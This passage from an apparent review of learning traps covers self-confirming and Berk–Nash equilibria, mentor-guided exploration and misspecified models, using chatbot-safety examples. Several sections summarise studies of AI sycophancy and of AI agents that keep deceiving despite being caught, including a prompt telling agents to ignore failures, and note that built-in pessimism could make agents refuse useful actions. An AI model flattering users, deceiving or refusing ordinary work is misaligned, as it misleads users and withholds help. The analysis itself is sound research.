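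A milder aversion can have the same effect. If the agent gives weight a to the worst case and 1 − a to the average, it values the new action at 0.55 − 0.25a, which is below 0.5 whenever a is more than 0.2. No matter how long it keeps to the routine, it learns nothing that would narrow the new action's range of 0.3 to 0.8. Similarly, a regulator who dislikes uncertainty may prefer a chatbot with a known complaint rate to a safer one that nobody has used yet.

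Economists call a dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2015) extended self-confirming equilibrium to players with this aversion. These players do not know which of their models is true, but they assume that one is. Formenti's master's thesis, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), studied players who suspect that all their models are wrong and so allow for departures from each model when deciding what to do.

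The thesis shows that, in this setting, more informative feedback reduces the set of actions that players can get stuck on, but greater aversion to uncertainty does not always enlarge it. For example, a learner who distrusts its models altogether may also distrust their predictions about its own routine, and may leave that routine for an untried option with a guaranteed result.

Formenti found that a regular relationship between aversion and persistence returns if players observe their own payoffs and if their doubts are, roughly speaking, consistent with what they have observed. The hospital whose chatbot harmed patients at other clinics does not meet the first condition. It might consider its chatbot a known risk compared with a new one, but it has never seen most of the harm.

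### Learning from a mentor

An agent can reduce the danger of exploring by leaving it to a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program and who chooses the action when the agent asks. Cohen and colleagues designed such an agent, called Mentee. It normally takes the action with the highest expected reward, and it explores only by letting the mentor choose. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's choice, the more likely it is to ask.

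Mentee is guaranteed to end up doing at least as well as the mentor, while its chance of asking the mentor falls to zero. This guarantee assumes that Mentee gives some prior probability to the real environment and to the mentor's actual policy, that it has a finite amount to learn, and that it does not look further and further ahead as time goes on.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid containing walls, sources of reward and traps with a permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than the mentor and three agents built to be asymptotically optimal, including one that used Thompson sampling. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor choose on about 7% of steps. The test was small, and a human mentor would not have this mentor's perfect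 knowledge of the traps.

Doing as well as a mentor is a much weaker guarantee than asymptotic optimality. If the mentor always goes around the corridor, the agent can keep believing the corridor is blocked. The agent may also come to harm when acting on its own if it wrongly predicts that an action is harmless.

The mentor could instead watch the agent and stop it from doing anything dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the mentor can recognise danger in time, because it interferes less with the agent. But some dangerous plans are so complicated that a mentor who only watches may fail to recognise the danger and let them through, whereas a mentor who chooses the actions would never carry them out.

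*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines a mentor with worst-case caution. The agent keeps just enough of its most probable world models to cover a share β of its total belief, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. Because this discourages exploration, the agent asks the mentor to act whenever the mentor seems likely to earn much more.

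This agent also ends up doing at least as well as the mentor, and asks less and less often. In addition, it will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The designers do not have to describe the event in advance, and the proof shows why. For any event E, imagine a twin of the real environment that is identical until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. As long as E has not happened, every observation is equally probable in both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the twin keeps its share of belief relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the twin remains among the models that the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent is the first to cause E is at most

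(1 − β) / (prior probability of the twin)

If the twin has a prior probability of one in a million, β must be within one hundred-millionth of 1 to keep this risk below 1%. The guarantee also assumes that the real environment is among the agent's models and that these models are rich enough to detect E. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that a computer could run the agent only with a very simple set of models.

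Like the feared environment in the dogmatic prior, the twin makes the agent avoid an action for fear of a consequence that the agent never tests. This is useful when E is a catastrophe, but the proof applies equally to good events, so the agent is just as unlikely to be the first to do something new and beneficial. It can still improve on the mentor in familiar ways. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, one earning twice as much as the other, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

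*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Stuart Russell, 2024) describes an agent whose aim is just to avoid catastrophe. The payoff in each round is the chance of getting through that round safely, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances while asking a mentor for help only a limited number of times.

Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, an agent must either ask for help constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, they found that the agent's regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both approach zero. Whether a human mentor's behaviour is regular enough to meet this condition probably depends on the task.

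### Trials limited in scale

An agent can also explore by itself within limits. Cohen and colleagues list methods that allow only actions from which the agent can probably return to where it was, or only actions that probably lead to situations like those it has already seen. They compare this to raising children, whose parents try to make sure that a mistake is survivable, so that it might break an arm but not a neck.

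These methods require the agent to have a correct belief about an action it has not yet taken. If the delivery robot wrongly believes that the corridor's floor will bear its weight, it discovers the error only when it falls through.

People who judge an AI system can limit it from outside. For example, a developer might give its chatbot access to prescriptions at one clinic out of a hundred, and have a pharmacist check every prescription before the patient receives it. The developer can then observe a situation that used to be off-path, and a mistake can harm only a few patients. But a rare fault will take about a hundred times as long to appear at one clinic as it would at a hundred. Some harms cannot appear in the trial. If the chatbot favours a particular drug, one clinic's orders will hardly affect the supply, and a shortage will come only when all hundred clinics order it.

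## Wrong world models that fit the data best

Exploration produces evidence for the truth, but a learner can use that evidence only if the truth is among its hypotheses. The guarantees for Thompson sampling and for Mentee both assume that the agent gives the real environment some probability, so they don't cover a misspecified learner, which gives it none. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) observes that people in many economic settings learn from data but exclude the process that generated it from their hypotheses.

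### The least bad hypothesis

Suppose a developer asks pharmacists to check its chatbot's dosing advice. The developer considers only two possibilities, that the chatbot gets 1% of doses wrong or that it gets 10% wrong. The true figure is 3%, and the pharmacists find 30 errors in 1,000 answers. A rate of 1% would predict 10 errors and a rate of 10% would predict 100. The likelihood ratio in favour of 1% is

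(0.01/0.10)³⁰ × (0.99/0.90)⁹⁷⁰ ≈ 14 billion

If the developer began with even odds, they are now practically certain that the chatbot's error rate is 1%, but the true rate is 3%. The next thousand answers will make them even more certain.

Thirty errors would be very unlikely if the rate were 1%, but applying Bayes' rule would not reveal this, because the rule only compares the hypotheses with each other. To notice the poor fit, the developer would have to look beyond the hypotheses on its list.

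Statisticians measure how badly a hypothesis fits with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible observation y, take the logarithm of its true probability Q(y) divided by its probability under the hypothesis, Q_θ(y). Then average these logarithms, weighting each by the true probability:

D(Q ‖ Q_θ) = Σ Q(y) ln( Q(y) / Q_θ(y) )

This is how much each observation would raise the log odds of the truth against the hypothesis, on average, if the truth were on the list. It is zero only when the hypothesis gives every observation its true probability. In the example, it is about 0.013 for the 1% hypothesis and 0.037 for the 10% hypothesis. Each answer therefore adds about 0.023 on average to the log odds of 1% against 10%, and a thousand answers produce the factor of 14 billion. Over many observations, a Bayesian learner's belief concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence,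 even if that divergence is large.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

The developer's belief about the error rate had no effect on the answers that the pharmacists checked. When a learner acts on its beliefs, its actions also determine which data its world models have to fit. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, defined a steady state for such learners. It has two conditions:

1. The learner's actions are optimal given its beliefs.
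2. The learner believes only in the world models that best fit the data that those actions produce.

The name joins John Nash's to that of R. H. Berk, who studied in 1966 where Bayesian beliefs end up when every hypothesis is wrong. To measure fit, Esponda and Pouzo average the Kullback–Leibler divergence over the learner's actions, giving each action x a weight σ(x) equal to the share of the time that the learner takes it:

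K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) × D( Q(·|x) ‖ Q_θ(·|x) )

An action the learner never takes has zero weight, so the data don't directly restrict beliefs about it. If the true world model is on the list, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is also a self-confirming equilibrium, in which the learner can be wrong only off-path. A misspecified learner can also be wrong about actions it takes all the time.

In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 10. It sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, so it earns 68 on average at the low price and 20 at the high price. The monopolist believes that average sales are a − bx, where x is the price. The values a = 42 and b = 4 would fit perfectly, but the monopolist considers only values of a from 33 to 40 and of b from 3 to 3.5.

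If the monopolist always charged 2, its best-fitting world model would be a = 40 and b = 3. This model predicts that charging 10 would sell 10 units and earn 100, so the monopolist would want to try that price. If it always charged 10, it would want to switch to 2. In the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, it charges 10 in one round out of 36 and believes that both prices earn about 67. Each time it charges 10, it earns on average 48 less than it would have by charging 2. However often it does this, it still believes that charging 10 sells 6.7 units on average, when the true figure is 2.

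Another example is an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, and then watches him perform again. The two performances are independent, so the comment makes no difference. A very poor performance will usually precede a better one, and a very good performance a worse one, because extremes are rare. The instructor's world models leave out this effect, called regression to the mean. In all of them, the second performance equals the first plus some effect of the comment, apart from chance. Since the instructor mostly criticises poor performances and praises good ones, he concludes that criticism helps and praise does harm.

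He then starts to criticise good performances too, held back only by the harm to his reputation from saying something untrue. If that harm is twice the distance between the performance and the average, Esponda and Pouzo's formulas imply that he will criticise about 81% of performances. He will believe that criticism improves the next performance by a third of a standard deviation and that praise lowers it by 1.4 standard deviations.

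The instructor keeps praising some students and criticising others, so neither action is off-path. Esponda and Pouzo point out that a misspecified learner's beliefs can be wrong "even if there is persistent experimentation". If the instructor's world model had allowed for regression to the mean, he could have learned that his comments had no effect by observing the same students.

Esponda and Pouzo proved that if the learners' behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but they did not guarantee that it settles down. Their main proof assumes that learners care only about the current round and that small random shocks affect their payoffs. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) uses a looser definition of equilibrium, in which different beliefs may justify different actions. For short-sighted learners, the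 two definitions agree if all the best-fitting world models make the same predictions for the actions the learner takes. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) applies Berk–Nash equilibrium to problems in which an action also affects the situation the learner faces next, as it does for a delivery robot.

A wrong world model does not always lead to bad decisions. In a third example from Esponda and Pouzo, a worker faces a tax whose rate rises with income. If she believes the tax is a fixed percentage of income, she underestimates the tax on additional earnings and works too much. If she believes it is a fixed amount plus a fixed percentage, she is still wrong, but she works exactly the right amount because her estimate of the tax on additional earnings is correct at her income level.

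A wrong world model can even be an advantage. He and Libgober studied populations whose members hold different world models and play games with one another, and found conditions in which a newcomer with a wrong model can do better than people with a correct one. For example, someone who thinks the outcome depends only on his own actions may act as if he had committed himself in advance, and opponents who understand the game will adapt to him. An agent's success therefore doesn't prove that its world model is correct.

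### A model of sycophancy

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu et al., 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents. Its first model concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users who are wrong. A user states a false belief, the agent either agrees or corrects it, and a rater approves or disapproves. The agent tries to maximize approval. In its world model, raters who approve of agreement with probability θ approve of correction with probability 1 − θ. This excludes raters who usually approve of both answers, or of neither.

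The assumption would be correct if raters always had to choose between an agreeing answer and an honest one, because choosing one would mean rejecting the other. It can be wrong when raters judge each answer separately. For example, they might approve of 60% of agreeing answers and 90% of honest ones.

An agent that always agrees gets approval 60% of the time and infers that θ is 0.6. It therefore expects honest answers to get approval only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. Its forecasts are exactly right for agreement and wrong only for honest answers, which it never tries.

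The bandit learner's estimate of option B stayed the same after it stopped choosing B. The sycophantic agent, however, grows more certain that honesty would do worse the longer it agrees, because it counts every approval of an agreeing answer as evidence against honesty.

For this reason, Thompson sampling would hardly help. Suppose an agent starts with a uniform prior over θ and receives approval for 600 of 1,000 agreeing answers. It then assigns a probability of less than one in a billion to θ being below one half, so it will almost never draw a world model in which honesty is the better choice.

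### How much exploration frees the agent

Xu and colleagues derive the best-fitting θ for any mixture of answers. In the agent's world models, a rater who approves of agreement and a rater who disapproves of honesty provide the same evidence, so θ is simply the share of rounds in which one or the other happens:

θ = (share of agreeing answers × their approval rate) + (share of honest answers × their disapproval rate)

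They do not work through how much exploration would free the agent in a case like this one, but the answer follows from their formula. If the agent answers honestly in a share h of rounds, then

θ = 0.6(1 − h) + 0.1h = 0.6 − 0.5h

Suppose the agent tries honesty in 5% of 1,000 rounds. It gets approval in 570 of the 950 rounds where it agrees and in 45 of the 50 where it is honest. The agent adds the 570 approvals of agreement to the 5 disapprovals of honesty and divides by 1,000, which gives a θ of 0.575. It then expects honest answers to get approval 42.5% of the time, although they got it 90% of the time, and it continues to prefer agreement.

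The agent prefers honesty only when θ is below 0.5, which requires h to be above 20%. θ depends on the share of honest answers in the data, not their number, so waiting longer makes no difference. After a million rounds with 5% honesty, raters would have approved of about 45,000 honest answers out of 50,000, and θ would still be 0.575. If the agent weights all its experience equally, a change of habit also takes time to have an effect. After 1,000 agreeing answers, it would typically need more than 250 honest ones in a row to prefer honesty.

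An agent that estimated the two approval rates separately would find 45 approvals out of 50 for honesty and 570 out of 950 for agreement, and would switch to honesty. It would eventually learn this however rarely it explored, as long as it never stopped exploring. An engineer who read the sycophantic agent's record would immediately see that honesty had the higher approval rate.

Always answering honestly is also a steady state, because the agent then infers a θ of 0.1, expects approval 90% of the time and has no reason to change. When raters approve of both kinds of answer more than half the time, the agent's early experience can therefore determine which kind it settles on. The table shows how the outcome depends on the approval rates.

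| Approval of agreement | Approval of honesty | Agent that assumes θ and 1 − θ | Agent that estimates both rates and keeps exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Below 50% | Agrees | Agrees |
| Below 50% | Above 50% | Is honest | Is honest |
| Above 50% | Above 50% | Can settle on either | Prefers the answer with more approval |
| Below 50% | Below 50% | Cannot settle on one answer | Prefers the answer with more approval |

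To explain the last row, suppose raters approve of 30% of agreeing answers and 40% of honest ones. While the agent agrees, it infers that honesty would get approval 70% of the time, so it switches. It then gets approval 40% of the time, infers that agreement would get it 60% of the time, and switches back. An agent that fitted its entire history would instead tend towards agreeing in a third of rounds and answering honestly in the rest, at which point both answers seem equally good.

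Xu and colleagues conclude that rewarding honesty more than agreement is not enough. This agent can get stuck if honesty earns approval 90% of the time and agreement 60%, but not if the rates are 55% and 45%, even though that gap is only a third as large. They apply the same mathematics to hallucination, in which a system confidently asserts something false, by replacing agreement with fluency.

Sycophancy alone is not evidence that an agent is misspecified. Xu and colleagues note that human raters often favour agreement over correctness. When they do, even an agent with a perfectly accurate world model would flatter its users, and changing its world model would not help.

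### Testing the sycophancy model

To test the model, Xu and colleagues gave language models a series of questions in which a user said something false, for example that the earth is flat. The language model had to choose between agreeing with the user and correcting them, and then received a score of 0 or 1. They told it to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to look at the record to see what earned it. They varied the two approval rates over a 10-by-10 grid and repeated each 50-step run with 10 random seeds.

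The experiments used six language models: two from the Qwen family, two of OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All six models were usually honest when raters approved of honesty more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. When these rates were reversed, the models mostly agreed with the user. When both rates were high, results varied widely between runs, and some runs became stuck on agreement. When both rates were low, the models switched between honesty and agreement most often.

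These patterns match the predictions, but other explanations fit them too. The language models' weights stayed fixed during the experiment, and the models adapted only through a record of their last ten steps, which the experimenters added to the prompt before each choice. After ten agreeing answers in a row, the record contained no information about honesty, so even a learner that could represent both approval rates might have become stuck on agreement if it did not explore. Frequent switching when both rates were low could come from simply trying something else after a failure.

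The case with 5% exploration would provide a sharper test. Experimenters could show a language model the record of 950 agreeing answers with 570 approvals and 50 honest answers with 45 approvals. If the model still chose agreement to get approval, that would be evidence that it treats agreement and honesty as opposites. If it chose honesty, a lack of exploration would better explain why it gets stuck.

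It is also uncertain how far the results apply to training, in which developers adjust a language model's weights using many ratings. Xu and colleagues cite theoretical work that treats a language model's learning from text in its context as a form of Bayesian inference. Even if that is right, a window of ten observations is very different from a training run.

### Risks that the agent cannot conceive of

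The second model in *Epistemic Traps* concerns an agent that can either act honestly, for a certain reward, or deceive someone, which pays more if it succeeds but carries a penalty if it fails. In the experiment, honesty pays 10, successful deception pays 100 and detection costs 100. The two actions are equally good when the probability of detection is

(100 − 10) / (100 − (−100)) = 0.45

Suppose the true probability is 80%. Deception then loses 60 on average, so an agent that knew the truth would be honest.

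The agent understands the payoffs but can only conceive of probabilities within a certain range. If it keeps deceiving, its estimate moves to the value in that range that is closest to the truth. If it never deceives, it learns nothing about the risk. Xu and colleagues prove that what happens then depends on where the range lies in relation to the threshold of 45%:

1. The whole range is below the threshold, for example from 0% to 10%. The agent fails four times out of five but settles on an estimate of 10%, the highest it can conceive of. It expects deception to earn 80 on average, and so it goes on deceiving. This is the only equilibrium.
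2. The range includes values on both sides, for example from 10% to 60%. An agent that keeps deceiving arrives at an estimate of 60%, expects to lose 20 on average, and stops. Honesty is an equilibrium and deception is not. But an honest agent receives no evidence about the risk, so a belief that it is only 10% would also fit everything it observes. If it held that belief, it would deceive.
3. The whole range is above the threshold, for example from 90% to 100%. The agent is always honest, and would be even if nobody ever detected deception.

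In the second case, deception is Berk–Nash rationalizable. Esponda and Pouzo introduced this condition in later work, and it is weaker than equilibrium. A set of actions meets the condition if each action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits the data that some mixture of actions from the set would produce. This covers behaviour that never settles down. Under the theorem's assumptions, every action a Bayesian learner keeps taking in the long run is rationalizable.

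However, a learner will not necessarily persist in a rationalizable behavior. In the second case, a short-sighted Bayesian agent that remembered all its failures would eventually stop deceiving for good, since endless deception would push its estimate to 60%, but an agent that forgot its failures might start again.

Xu and colleagues' claim that no amount of real-world evidence can end deception in the first case is true only if the agent considers a fixed range of probabilities that includes none above the threshold. Suppose instead that the agent is almost certain the risk is 10% but assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the risk being 80%. After ten attempts with eight failures, the likelihood ratio in favour of 80% is about 830,000, so the odds are already close to even. One more failure raises them to between six and seven to one, and the agent stops deceiving, so a very small initial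 doubt would be enough to end the deception within about a dozen attempts.

### Prompts that told agents what to believe

In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues had the same six language models play this game. They created three kinds of agent using system prompts, the instructions a language model receives before its task. They varied the true probability of detection from 0% to 100% in increments of ten percentage points. Each run again lasted 50 steps, with a record of the last ten steps and 10 random seeds for each condition. They measured the share of deceptive choices in the last 20 steps.

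| Agent | Risks that its prompt allowed | Deception in the last 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Below 10% | Close to 100%, even as detection became certain |
| Conflicted | 10% to 60% | Intermediate; it fell as the risk rose, but often not to zero above 45% |
| Pessimistic | Above 90% | Close to zero, even when there was no risk |

An agent that knew the true risk would have switched abruptly from deception to honesty at 45%, but none of the three did. The overconfident agents kept losing 100 on nearly every step when they could have gained 10.

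The prompts did more than set each agent's range of possible beliefs, which is how Xu and colleagues interpret them. The overconfident agents' prompt cast them as hackers and included the line "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". An agent that just followed this instruction would produce the result in the table, whatever probabilities it could conceive of. The pessimistic agents' prompt made safety their highest priority, which gave them a different goal as well as a different belief. The conflicted agents had instructions to estimate the risk from how often they had failed and to keep the estimate between 10% and 60%.

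A better test would give agents the same optimistic starting estimate but no instruction about updating. If they still deceived after dozens of failures, this would suggest that something from their training limited what they could believe. The ten-step record could also have affected the conflicted agents, because after ten honest steps it no longer contained any failures.

The experiment does show that a few sentences in a prompt can make an agent disregard repeated failures in its own record. That could happen in a deployed system if, say, a company told its agent to be confident and persistent. But the false belief would be the agent's. People who read its logs would see the failures and would not be under the same instruction.

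### Building in pessimism

Xu and colleagues recommend that developers create agents of the third kind, an approach they call Subjective Model Engineering. They propose adding a separate component that assesses risk and cannot output a probability below a set limit. They also propose including more examples of failure and caution in the training data, and finding and disabling the parts of a neural network that represent a low probability of detection. They argue that such an agent would be safe whatever the real risk was, because it could never believe that deception was worthwhile.

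How pessimistic the agent must be depends on what it stands to gain. In the experiment's game, an agent that can only conceive of risks between 50% and 100% is always honest. If successful deception paid 1,000 and not 100, the threshold would rise to

(1,000 − 10) / (1,000 + 100) = 0.90

The agent's range would then include values on both sides of the threshold, so the guarantee would no longer hold. Developers would have to set the limit high enough for the most tempting opportunity the agent would ever meet, and they may not know what that is.

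Permanent pessimism is itself a false belief when the real risk is low. That may be acceptable if the pessimism only prevents deception. But if the same component also estimated the risks of ordinary actions, the agent might refuse useful ones, and its risk estimates would not change however often others succeeded.

### Averages that hide a danger

The people who judge an AI system can also have a misspecified model of it. Suppose a hospital checks its chatbot's dosing advice and assumes that the error rate is the same for every drug. In fact, 1% of the chatbot's answers about common drugs and 20% of its answers about rare drugs contain errors. Rare drugs account for 2% of questions.

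In 10,000 answers, the hospital will find about 98 errors among the 9,800 on common drugs and 40 among the 200 on rare drugs. It will add these up and estimate an error rate of 1.38%. If it considers anything below 2% acceptable, it will conclude that the chatbot is safe for all its patients. Another 100,000 answers would make the estimate more precise without changing it much. Patients who take rare drugs would still face a risk about 14 times as high as the hospital believes.

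These failures are on-path, the checks find them, and they count against the chatbot. But the hospital fits a single error rate to all the answers, most of which are about common drugs. As with the sycophantic agent, some additional testing might not be enough. If a share r of the checked answers were about rare drugs, the estimated error rate would be 0.01 + 0.19r, which exceeds 2% only when r is above about 5%.

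The hospital can correct this mistake more easily than it could correct a belief it had never tested, because it already has the evidence. Someone who thought of counting the errors for common and rare drugs separately would find the difference in the existing records, as long as they show which drug each answer was about. If the hospital had kept only the total number of errors, it would have to start checking again.

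## How contrary evidence is missed or explained away

The hospital that fitted one error rate to every drug could correct itself once somebody thought of a rival model with separate rates for common and rare drugs. People often compare their models with alternatives, and this corrects many errors, but it cannot distinguish between two models that predict the same observations. It also depends on someone recording the contrary evidence, reading it correctly and counting it against the right belief.

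### Comparing a model with its rival

Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studied a learner who uses one world model and knows of a rival. The learner chooses actions that look best under the current model and calculates the Bayes factor after each observation:

λ = P(data so far | rival) / P(data so far | current model)

If a model doesn't specify a number, such as the demand for a product, its probability for the data is an average over the possible values, weighted by the learner's prior. The learner switches to the rival model when λ rises above a threshold α > 1, and switches back if λ later falls below 1/α. Ba mentions that statisticians have recommended a threshold of 20 for strong evidence.

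This rule would correct the developer who considered only error rates of 1% and 10% when the true rate was 3%. If someone proposed 3% as a rival to 1%, 30 errors in 1,000 answers would be about 520,000 times more probable at 3% than at 1%. The Bayes factor in favor of 3% would typically pass 20 after about 230 answers.

In Ba's terms, a model persists if there is a positive probability that the learner eventually settles on it for good. Some wrong models persist even when the rival is the truth. One of Ba's examples is an artist who can make an effort of 0, 1 or 2. An effort of a costs a(a + 0.5), and average sales are

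(a + talent) × demand

The artist's talent is 1 and demand is 2. An effort of 1 is best, since it earns 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, compared with 2 for no effort and 1 for an effort of 2. The artist doesn't know the demand and estimates it from his sales, but his belief about his talent is fixed.

Suppose he is overconfident and believes his talent is 2. If he starts with an effort of 1 and the correct estimate of demand, he expects to sell 6 but sells 4. He blames the market and lowers his estimate of demand to 4/3, at which point making no effort looks better. He then sells 2 on average, concludes that demand is only 1, and sees even less reason to make an effort. His forecasts are now right, because his believed talent of 2 times his believed demand of 1 equals his average sales of 2. A rival model with the correct talent and demand also predicts sales of 2, so further sales give him no reason to switch.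 He goes on earning 2 when he could earn 2.5.

An underconfident artist, who believes his talent is 0, cannot settle on one level of effort in this way. At an effort of 1, he sells 4 and infers a demand of 4, which makes an effort of 2 look better. At an effort of 2, he sells 6 and infers a demand of 3, which makes an effort of 1 look better. He keeps alternating, and no single level of demand fits both results if his talent is 0. A rival model with the correct talent fits both, so the evidence for it grows until it passes any threshold.

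Ba proved that, given a suitable prior, a model can persist against every possible rival if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that the learner has some chance of reaching and never leaving. A Berk–Nash equilibrium is not enough, because its predictions may be wrong about outcomes the learner actually observes, and a rival that predicts those outcomes better can replace it. The threshold does not affect which models meet this condition, so even a very stubborn artist eventually gives up underconfidence.

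The threshold does affect how firmly the learner must believe the wrong model's conclusion at the start. To keep his model against every rival, the overconfident artist must initially assign a probability of at least 1/α to demand being 1, which is 5% for a threshold of 20. If he began with 2%, then even if he never made an effort, the Bayes factor in favour of a rival that contained only the truth would approach 1/0.02 = 50, and he would switch. If he began with 10%, it would approach only 10, which is too low to make him switch.

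A correct model has the same disadvantage if it spreads its prior over many possibilities, so a simple wrong model is sometimes more likely to persist than a complicated correct one. Ba applies this to people who choose which news outlets to follow, and shows that a two-sided view of politics can replace a more accurate view that includes a middle position.

These results depend on how the learner compares models. In the *Online Appendix for “Robust Misspecified Models”* (2025), Ba considers a learner who compares the best-fitting version of each model and ignores how many versions each model has. If there is no limit on how flexible rival models can be, no model can persist against all of them with such a learner. Even the correct model can't, because a flexible enough rival will eventually fit the random variation in the data.

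Ba's learner also never takes an action to find out which model is better. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, an earlier version of the paper, states this assumption explicitly. If the learner did explore, a rival model could explain the results much better. The sycophantic agent in Xu and colleagues' model continued to prefer agreement after giving honest answers in 5% of 1,000 rounds, because it could not represent the approval rates for agreement and honesty separately. A rival model with rates of 60% for agreement and 90% for honesty would make those 1,000 results about 250 billion times more probable than the agent's best estimate did. An agent that compared the two models would switch to the rival. If the sycophantic agent had never answered honestly, both models would have fitted its record equally well.

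A learner might suspect that its model leaves something out without having a specific alternative in mind. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) studies an agent whose suspicion fades as its model explains past observations well. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the model explains everything the agent observes, so the suspicion would fade even though the model was wrong.

### Evidence that nobody keeps

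Ba's learner uses all the available data, but real people have to choose what to notice and record, and they may base that choice on the belief that needs correcting. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2018), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, call this channelled attention. In reply to the objection that people with a mistaken theory should notice when something happens that is unlikely under that theory, they argue that people ignore and discard information that would be unimportant if the theory were true.

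For example, a hospital that believes its chatbot is equally reliable for every drug has no reason to record which drug each error concerned. It might record only the total, 138 errors in 10,000 answers. A single error rate of 1.38% fits this total as well as the true rates of 1% for common drugs and 20% for rare ones, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the total can't show that the belief is false. If the hospital had recorded the drugs, the same errors would favour the true rates by a factor of more than 10³⁴.

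The pharmacists knew which drug each error involved when they marked it, but nobody kept that information. An AI agent that keeps only a summary of its experience can lose evidence in the same way.

In a later version of their work, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues examine which mistakes people discover by accident, from data they already consider relevant. Suppose a specialist clinic starts using the chatbot, and the share of questions about rare drugs rises from 2% to 10%. The hospital still counts only total errors, but it now finds about 290 in 10,000 answers instead of the expected 138. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, so the hospital has a reason to look for the cause. But it may wrongly conclude that the chatbot has become less reliable for every drug, and it cannot sort the old errors by drug to check.

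### Evidence that people misread

A learner may also keep a contrary observation but mistake it for a favourable one. In *First Impressions Matter*, Rabin and Schrag (1999) modelled confirmatory bias, the tendency to misinterpret new information as support for what one already believes. They found that a strong enough bias can leave a learner nearly certain of a false hypothesis even after an infinite amount of information.

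Suppose a reviewer receives monthly reports on a chatbot that is in fact unsafe. For an unsafe system, 70% of reports are worrying and 30% are reassuring, and for a safe system the percentages are reversed. The reviewer starts out thinking the chatbot is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and reads reports correctly while undecided. Once they lean one way, they misread 40% of the reports that point the other way. They don't realize this, so they give every report full weight.

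If the first few reports happen to be reassuring, the reviewer leans towards "safe". Although 70% of reports are worrying, the reviewer now recognises only 60% of those as worrying. To them, 42% of all reports (0.7 × 0.6) look worrying and 58% look reassuring. On average, each new report makes them more confident that the chatbot is safe.

The reviewer may still recover if several worrying reports come close together and the reviewer recognises them all as worrying. A reviewer who doesn't recover becomes more and more certain of the false belief. In the example, the probability of this is about 13%. It would be zero if the reviewer misread fewer than two in seven worrying reports, because the reviewer would then still read most reports as worrying.

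Rabin and Schrag also found that people with this bias are overconfident, and that a hypothesis they weakly favour after a lot of evidence may be more likely false than true. Suppose the reviewer has leaned towards "safe" since the first report and has now noted 11 reassuring reports and 10 worrying ones. The reviewer thinks the chatbot is 70% likely to be safe. Someone who knew about the bias would realise that some of the 11 were probably worrying reports the reviewer had misread, and that none of the 10 were reassuring. They would put the probability below 2%.

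Further reports might still correct this reviewer, but there is about a 37% chance that they would make the false belief permanent. A second person who had not yet formed an opinion would be a more reliable remedy, because they could read the original reports and would find most of them worrying. This works only if the organisation has kept the reports, not just the reviewer's classification of them.

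### Blaming something else

People may also recognise a contrary observation but count it against a different belief. If an AI system does something dangerous in a test, the system may be unsafe, or the test may have been flawed. According to what philosophers call the Duhem–Quine thesis, a failed prediction shows that at least one assumption behind it is false, but not which one.

Gershman (2018) gives two examples from astronomy in *How to never be wrong*. Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Le Verrier and Adams attributed this to the gravity of an unknown planet, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier then explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the irregularity.

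Under Bayes' rule, how much a contrary result should lower confidence in each assumption depends on how probable each assumption was beforehand. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that its system is safe and, independently, 80% confident that it configured a test properly. An incident then occurs in the test that would be impossible if both beliefs were true and would have a probability of 0.5 otherwise.

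| Possibility | Before the incident | Probability of the incident | After the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, properly configured | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe, misconfigured | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Unsafe, properly configured | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Unsafe, misconfigured | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

The developer's belief that the system is safe falls only from 0.95 to 0.79, while its belief that the configuration was right falls from 0.80 to 0.17. Gershman gives a general formula for this, due to the philosopher Michael Strevens. If h is the main belief, a the other assumption and d the observation that rules out both being true, then

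P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

The developer had better reason to trust the system than the configuration, so it is rational for the developer to put most of the blame on the configuration, and it may well be right.

If nobody then checks the configuration, repeating the same test won't change the developer's belief in safety. Another incident has a probability of 0.5 under all three remaining possibilities, so the likelihood ratios are 1 and the belief stays at 0.79, even after a hundred incidents.

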